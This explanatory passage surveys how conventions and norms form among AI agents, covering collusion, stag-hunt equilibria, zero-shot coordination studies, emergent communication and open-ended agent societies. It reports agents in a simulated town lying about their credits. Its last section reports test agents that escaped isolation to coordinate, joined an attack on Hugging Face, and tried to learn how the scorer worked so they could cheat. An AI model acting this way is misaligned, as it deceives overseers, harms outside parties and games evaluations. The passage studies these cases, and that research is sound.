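Sellers that collude on prices rely on the same kind of reciprocity as delivery agents that exchange warnings. The difference is that collusion harms buyers, whereas exchanging warnings harms nobody outside the exchange.

In the two-seller market, moving from the competitive price to the collusive one raises the sellers' combined profit by 22.9 per period and lowers buyers' benefit by 38.8, using the standard measure for this kind of demand, which Lee also uses. Buyers lose about 1.7 for every 1 that the sellers gain. The remaining 15.9 of the buyers' loss goes to nobody, mostly because 21 people who would have bought at the competitive price no longer do.

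Hiding agents' histories or making them less patient would reduce collusion, but it would also stop delivery agents from reciprocating warnings. Restrictions therefore need to depend on what the agents are cooperating about. Even competing sellers can cooperate in ways that help buyers, for example by warning each other about a contaminated ingredient. An operator that judges its agents only by their combined reward cannot tell helpful cooperation from collusion, because a successful cartel also raises that reward.

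## What goes wrong when agents are rewarded only for coordinating?

Agents rewarded only for agreeing can settle on something that serves them badly, because the reward doesn't depend on what they agree about. A price cartel, by contrast, at least benefits its members. In the naming games, agents got the same reward for any matching word, which did no harm because one word was as good as another. For most conventions that matter in practice, some options are better than others.

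### Settling for the safe option

Suppose two delivery agents each earn 4 if they meet at the depot and carry a heavy parcel together. An agent that turns up alone earns nothing. Either agent can instead earn 3 by delivering small parcels by itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
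|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

"Both stag" and "both hare" are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. But if A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is better when *p* is below 3/4. An agent that considers its partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. This makes "both hare" the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one agents choose when they are most unsure of each other.

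If agents were rewarded only for matching, both equilibria would give the same reward, so agents that had settled on hare would have no reason to switch. Rewarding them with the game's actual payoffs may not be enough either. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models agents that see an incomplete sample of past play, choose the best response to it and occasionally make mistakes. Suppose each agent samples ten past choices.

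1. If everyone has been hunting stag, three mistaken hares in the sample lower the expected payoff from stag to 2.8, and the agent switches to hare.
2. If everyone has been hunting hare, the agent switches to stag only after eight mistaken stags, which raise the expected payoff to 3.2.

When 1% of choices are mistakes, about one sample in 9,000 contains at least three mistakes, and about one in 200 trillion contains at least eight. Each agent that switches also adds to the record that others sample, so a few switches can lead the rest of the population to switch. The population therefore leaves the stag convention far more easily than it returns to it, and if mistakes are rare enough, it hunts hare almost all the time in the long run.

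Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached the same result for large populations in which successful strategies spread and random changes keep occurring. They also found that the population settles on the better equilibrium if both strategies have the same worst payoff. In the stag hunt, the worst payoff is 0 for stag and 3 for hare. If hare also earned 0 whenever the partner chose stag, both worst payoffs would be 0, and stag would be the better choice once *p* exceeded 3/7.

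An operator can use this by reducing the loss from failed attempts at the better convention. If an agent that waits alone at the depot gets 2.5 instead of 0, stag is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third, and it becomes the convention that lasts.

The long-run outcome may take too long to arrive to matter, as with the bargaining classes that almost never broke down. It also depends on how agents sample the past. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, describes a variant by Hurkens in which an agent can draw the same past game several times. A single mistake can then fill an agent's whole sample and upset either convention, so neither is favoured. Even without this kind of risk, agents can stay with a worse option if each follows the majority, although none of them would have chosen that option.

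### Private conventions and unfamiliar partners

Agents that find a good convention together may still fail to coordinate with other partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn its payoff only if they pull the same one. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

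In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the pair settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Another pair, trained separately, probably settles on a different one. If the levers have no labels, two strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine and earn an average of 0.11. They could earn 0.9 by both choosing the odd lever, which each can identify. Self-play never selects that lever because it pays a trained pair less than the other nine.

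Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, other-play, that does select it. Let φ be a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. Other-play chooses the strategies π_A and π_B that maximise

E_φ[*J*(π_A, φ(π_B))],

where *J* is the pair's payoff and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. A convention like "pull the third lever" rarely survives the shuffle, but "pull the odd one" always does.

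Training against a varied set of partners would not help here if those partners all came from self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that none of these partners would pull the odd lever, so the best response would be to guess among the other nine.

Treutlein and colleagues also showed that other-play can fail when several solutions are equally good. Suppose two agents choose between two identical levers twice, and their first choices match. They could then both repeat the choice or both switch. Both rules work however the levers are labelled, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches. Agreeing on a tie-breaker beforehand solves the problem, but the tie-breaker is another arbitrary convention that strangers would lack.

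The card game Hanabi was an early test of these ideas. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other limited hints, and can score at most 25 points. In a 2020 study by Hu and colleagues, self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner read it as "play your second". Other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. With 20 human players, an other-play agent averaged 15.75 and a self-play agent 9.15.

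Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models' shared knowledge of words often did not help them in such games, though one would expect it to. In one game, agent A sees a cat or a dog and B has to name it. The pair gains 10 if B is right and loses 10 if B is wrong. A can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or spend 5 to remove a wall so that B sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5. If B always guesses, signalling does better only when B has more than a 3/4 chance of reading the light as A intended, the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

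Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning of the light was more natural, then used "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse, although a copy should be the easiest partner to predict. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

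Words can also create a rival convention. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and another had a big red arrow beside it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving every agent the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently removed the wall. But in games where agents could have built a convention as they played, the instruction made them too cautious to try.

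Newer models do far better when they can prepare. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test their programs only against copies. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, the average scores over six kitchen layouts were:

| | With its training partner or a copy | With a partner from a separate run |
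|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. The models probably did not succeed by recalling published solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the models also did well on two new ones.

The researchers' instructions made a large difference. When they told the models to maximise their score with copies of themselves, more capable models scored higher with copies but also had a wider gap between their scores with copies and with independent partners. When they asked for a high score with independent partners, more capable models did better with those partners. Greater ability therefore makes agents better at whichever kind of coordination the objective specifies, including private coordination between copies.

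A partner from a separate run of the same method is still fairly familiar. The Hanabi results of Chirra and colleagues include a less familiar partner, a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

| | With its training partner or a copy | With a partner from a separate run | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
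| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by that program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.7 |

Adding randomness during training discourages arbitrary habits and almost closes the gap between separate runs, but agents trained this way still score only 4.4 with the bot. Written conventions help much more, but only with partners that follow them. With bots trained on records of human games, Fable's score fell slightly after it read the conventions, from 19.3 to 18.2.

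Chirra and colleagues' programs had been tested for hours, whereas an agent that chooses each move as it comes has had no such testing. Better models alone may not fix this, since Hayler and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Even the tested programs sometimes scored lower with independently written partners than with copies of themselves. On one layout that requires agents to form a convention during play, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies and 120 with independently written partners.

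### Success without a shared language

Even within a group, agents can communicate successfully without agreeing on what to call things. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten small neural networks on a pointing game. A speaker sees several images and indicates one of them by sending one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The listener has to pick out the right image.

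The researchers measured success separately from conventionality, the chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same thing in the same scene.

| | Objects in photos: success | Objects in photos: conventionality | Faces: success | Faces: conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents swap roles and imitate | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Agents swap roles only | 99.1% | 53.8% | 98.6% | 68.4% |
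| Fixed speakers and listeners | 97.9% | 1.6% | 88.5% | 13.8% |

In the bottom row, five agents always spoke and five always listened. For photos, conventionality was barely above the 1% expected from random choice among 100 symbols, yet listeners almost always picked the right object. Each speaker had its own symbols, and the listeners learned them all. No speaker had to understand another, so the speakers had no need to develop a shared vocabulary.

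Swapping roles provides some of that push, because an agent uses the same internal representations to speak and to listen. Imitation adds more by training the listener, after each round, to produce the symbol it has just received in that situation. Imitation made little difference to success, and lowered it slightly in three of the four image collections, so a researcher who tracked only success would see no reason to include it.

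The benefit of imitation appears when a newcomer joins. In a version with colours and 100 agents, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to understand a group that had learned without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to understand one that had imitated strongly. Imitation had little effect in groups with fixed roles, raising conventionality for faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%.

Language-model agents can also succeed with an ambiguous code. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, such as a small red circle. The receiver saw four of the objects and had to identify the target from a message of two or three letters. Agents that remembered only their last 20 rounds were right 66% of the time by the end, but the sender's usual message for 75% of the objects was shared with another object.

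Such collisions are easy to miss because the receiver chooses among only four candidates. If every message stands for two objects, the other object that shares the target's message is among the remaining three candidates three times in seven, and the receiver then has to guess between the two. It still chooses correctly 79% of the time, even though no message identifies a single object.

How agents stored what they had learned affected both their success and the code they used. They reached 83% when the program compiled a public table of messages that had worked before, but they could read the convention from the table instead of forming their own. With 25 possible messages, agents with a private notebook reached 87%, compared with 75% for agents without one. With exactly eight messages for eight objects, agents with and without a notebook both averaged 54%, because an early collision, in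 which two objects got the same message, left only one unused message that could repair it, and the two agents rarely found it together.

Senders sometimes gave an old message a new meaning, which made the notes in the receiver's notebook wrong. These results come from one model and mostly one to three runs per setting, so the ranking of memory designs is tentative, but the arithmetic of the four candidates holds for any model.

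### What to measure besides agreement

In the parked van example, an agent gets a reward of 2 for going first, 1 for giving way and 0 for a standoff. Suppose the agents could settle on any of four rules, and that strangers go first or give way at random unless the rule is public. Under the fourth rule, both agents avoid the van by driving on the sidewalk. Each gets a reward of 2, but pedestrians are worse off by 3.

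| | Agreement | Average payoff | Lower of the two payoffs | Average payoff with a stranger | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always goes first | 100% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Turns, by a private code | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Turns, by a public rule | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both use the sidewalk | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Agreement does not distinguish these rules, and the ranking changes with each of the other columns. Payoff needs to be compared with what the best available convention would earn, because hare hunters look successful next to agents that fail to coordinate but earn only three quarters of what they could. For fairness, the lowest earner's payoff is more informative than the average, and payoffs over short periods are more informative than totals, as the turn-taking experiments showed.

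Testing with outsiders requires partners that the developer did not produce, as the human-convention bot showed. It is also useful to measure how long a newcomer takes to learn the convention, because a group's members can coordinate well with each other using a code that is slow to learn. The people who supervise the agents are outsiders too, and they may find the agents' symbols hard to interpret. In Toquebiau and colleagues' experiment, one symbol corresponded to faces that were smiling, young and blond, a combination for which people have no single word.

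Effects on third parties, like a cartel's harm to buyers, do not appear in the agents' own rewards. In the table, the sidewalk rule is best on every measure taken from the agents. When pedestrians are included, it yields a total of 1 per meeting, while each of the others yields 3. An operator could add the pedestrians' loss to the reward, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it. If the loss had less than a third of the weight of the agents' own gains, the agents would still do best to use the sidewalk.

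## Do norms also form in open-ended agent societies?

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what agents could choose and usually what each choice earned. Agents that talk freely, pick their own partners and pursue several aims have no fixed list of choices and payoffs, so it is harder to tell a norm from a coincidence.

Three kinds of evidence would show that a norm exists: agents expect one another to act in a certain way, they object or retaliate when one does not, and the behaviour changes if researchers change the group's history, for example by editing memories. Without the expectations and objections, a regularity may be only a habit. If it does not depend on history, it may be a trait that every copy of a model has, like the shared preference for one name in Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark.

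### Fifty agents with no task

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 Qwen3.5-122B agents different personas and no goal. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing, and each wrote its own memory. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

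In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first and then only a few. Alisch and colleagues call a pair a sustained dyad once it has been in contact for seven hours in a row. Fewer than 20% of sustained dyads fell silent from one hour to the next, compared with 57% of other pairs in contact.

On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained dyads in each world. If every pair were equally likely to become one, only 3.5 pairs would be expected to do so in four or more worlds. But if the same agents are sociable in every world, some of their pairings will recur by chance. A stricter chance model therefore keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each world the same and shuffles who those partners are.

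| Worlds in which the pair became a sustained dyad | Pairs observed | Pairs expected with shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2 |

Twenty-three pairs recurred in four or more worlds, almost twice the 12 that the stricter model predicts, and this is unlikely to be luck. All ten worlds began with the same personas and empty memories, so the excess probably comes from the personas, or from how the language model plays them. The gap between 3.5 and 12 expected pairs shows that the same agents tended to be sociable each time. But 370 of the 544 pairs formed in only one world, and the 23 recurring pairs account for about one in eight of the dyads counted across all ten worlds. The personas therefore seem to influence how many lasting partners an agent has, while who those partners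 are depends mostly on what happened in each world.

Having similar personalities did not make two agents more likely to form a lasting pair. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate, but using these emotions did not improve on predictions based on how much the two agents talked.

The recurrence may also be specific to one model. In ten worlds running Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs recurred in three or more worlds, fewer than the 21 expected by chance. In a single world running Gemini 3.8 Flash, each agent was in regular contact with 39 of the 49 others on average, which left few selective pairs that could recur.

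Alisch and colleagues also tested the separate effects of memory and persona by swapping them between agents. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then exchanged memories between it and 20 ordinary agents, one at a time. Receiving either the other agent's memory or its persona moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other's behaviour on a battery of tests. All 20 swaps used the same authoritarian agent, so other personas might have a stronger or weaker effect.

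The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, for 24 hours in a running world. Without the swap, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, addressed 574 messages to Leonard. After the swap, Mary addressed none to Leonard and 30 to Jacquelynn, which now had Leonard's memory.

These relationships clearly depend on history, but that isn't enough to make them norms, because two agents may keep talking without either expecting it of the other. Researchers could test for such expectations by blocking one partner's messages for a few hours and seeing whether the other complains, or whether third parties start to treat the silent agent differently.

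### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the same name built by the company Emergence AI. Its five towns, each with ten agents, ran for up to 15 days. Agents had to earn energy and died if they ran out or if the others voted to remove them. They could propose laws at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% approval. They could also punch, steal and commit arson, although their instructions prohibited all three.

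The towns started out identical except for the models that ran the agents. The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from *Emergence World*, the developers' own post, published by Emergence AI.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
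| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 |

Crime counts did not predict which towns collapsed. The Gemini town had the most crimes but lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days because they didn't take the actions needed to survive. If energy had been free, the GPT-5-mini town might have looked peaceful and successful. A low crime count is also hard to interpret because agents read the prohibitions in the town's constitution, their own instructions and the tool descriptions, so the Claude agents may have just been following instructions.

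The rules also prohibited deception, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of it in the Claude town, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The Grok town had four confirmed cases but lasted only about four days, so the two towns had similar daily rates.

The new articles are better evidence of a norm because the agents wrote them. The Claude agents adopted articles on topics such as taxing inaction and settling wagers, and 98% of their votes were in favour. But the paper did not measure whether the agents obeyed the articles or objected when others broke them. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, compared groups with and without voting in their lake experiment, and the groups that voted survived longer.

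Emergence AI also concludes that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours, because Claude agents in the mixed town took up intimidation and theft. The evidence looks much weaker in the paper's breakdown. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions, of which three were violations, all by the same agent. The breakdown lists 237 violations for the whole town, while the post reports 352. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237, but the third committed only three, so the model alone does not explain the differences between agents.

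Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own. The paper suggests that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, so they may have had fewer aggressive partners to fight. The paper also suggests that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. The developers' post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

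The developers ran each town several times and report that the general outcomes were consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each. They also make no causal claims about the models. The comparison varied the model and kept the starting history the same, whereas a test for norms needs to keep the model the same and vary the history. For example, Claude agents could be restarted with the memories and constitution of the Gemini town. If they still committed no crimes, the model would probably explain their behavior. If they started stealing, and objected to agents that refused to, they would have acquired a norm from the town's history.

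### Moltbook and the problem of human owners

Many people run the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so nobody controls the starting conditions. Alisch and colleagues cite some of the first studies of the site. Sodano and colleagues found that its network has an unusually concentrated core, and Cha and Kim describe claims about identity there as coming disproportionately from a few accounts. A custom could spread from these accounts, much as committed agents at the hubs of a network can overturn a convention. But the custom could equally come from the instructions of a few owners, and concentration alone does not show that agents expect anything of one another.

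Changing what an agent sees would help separate the possible causes of a custom. If owners are steering their agents, the custom should change when the owners change their instructions, even if the agents cannot see anyone else's posts. If agents are imitating their training data, a new agent with neutral instructions and an empty feed should follow the custom from its first post. If the agents formed the custom as a norm, the new agent should adopt it only after reading other posts, and should learn a different custom from a different feed. Agents with unrelated owners should also object when the new agent breaks the custom.

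### Agents that gave up their own tasks

*AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reported that agents had sacrificed their own chances of success to help a group. The cases come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of them impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Most were trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

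Some experiments risked ending the run of the agent that carried them out. Recruiters looked for volunteers, often among agents with little budget left. One volunteer's record stops immediately after its experiment, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat it. Another agent with a large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. But the agent that first proposed a risky way of learning about the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

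METR mentions "a number of" such cases in its main findings but gives no total. The closest figure is for the attack, where an AI classifier identified helping peers as a motive for 21 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and getting access to the scorer or information about it as a motive for 97.

The volunteers often thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing and that an experiment has a 1% chance of letting 200 others pass. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes of its own and adds 2 for others, so it would volunteer even if it cared only a hundredth as much about another agent's success as about its own. But OpenAI was not checking how agents had found their answers, so those that already had the right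 one could have passed by submitting it.

Reciprocity cannot explain these sacrifices, because an agent whose run has ended cannot receive anything in return. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents. About 95% of the agents were also copies of the same research model. In the i24NEWS report, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible causes: training that makes models agreeable and so easy to pressure, human writing about solidarity, and training that rewards a shared goal. No one has tested these explanations on this incident, but researchers could test the first by varying how hard other agents press a volunteer and seeing whether it still agrees.

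One exchange comes close to showing a norm of keeping promises. An agent had promised to run a self-sacrificing experiment, then tried to put it off by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent's reasoning cited fairness as well as the benefit to others, and it apparently decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did. The second agent clearly expected the promise to be kept, but a single exchange does not show that the whole group shared that expectation.

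The agents also developed rules for shared files, under which one agent owned a file and others could call for a hold or veto a change. When one owner stopped responding, another agent looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the missing file only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked that agent. Other agents ignored holds or left almost no time for a veto. At least one agent found its work overwritten and set out to restore it and post a veto. These cases are evidence of both expectations and reactions, although the agents didn't always follow the rules.

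It is less clear how much depended on the group's history. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones within about two days, so the tendency to build them did not depend on any one board's history. More than one agent also seems to have invented personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first one, and others copied the idea only after a second agent apparently came up with it about five hours later.

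Starting messages with "zz" looks more like a convention. The prefix put messages at the top of the list, but other prefixes could have done the same, and METR suggests that the board's founder may have taken it from a repository name it happened to see. Another board from the same week used a different mechanism, and its messages did not start with "zz".

Other agents' behaviour also influenced how agents treated outsiders. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". This resembles Bicchieri's example of people who excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays. Yet when one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social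 engineering, and the first complied.

METR relied on AI agents to read most of the records and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. OpenAI has deactivated the main model, so outside researchers cannot rerun the events with it. Researchers could still place other models on harmless copies of such a board, with records showing earlier agents respecting vetoes on some copies and ignoring them on others. If newcomers followed whichever practice they found and objected to agents that broke it, the board's history would be sustaining a norm.
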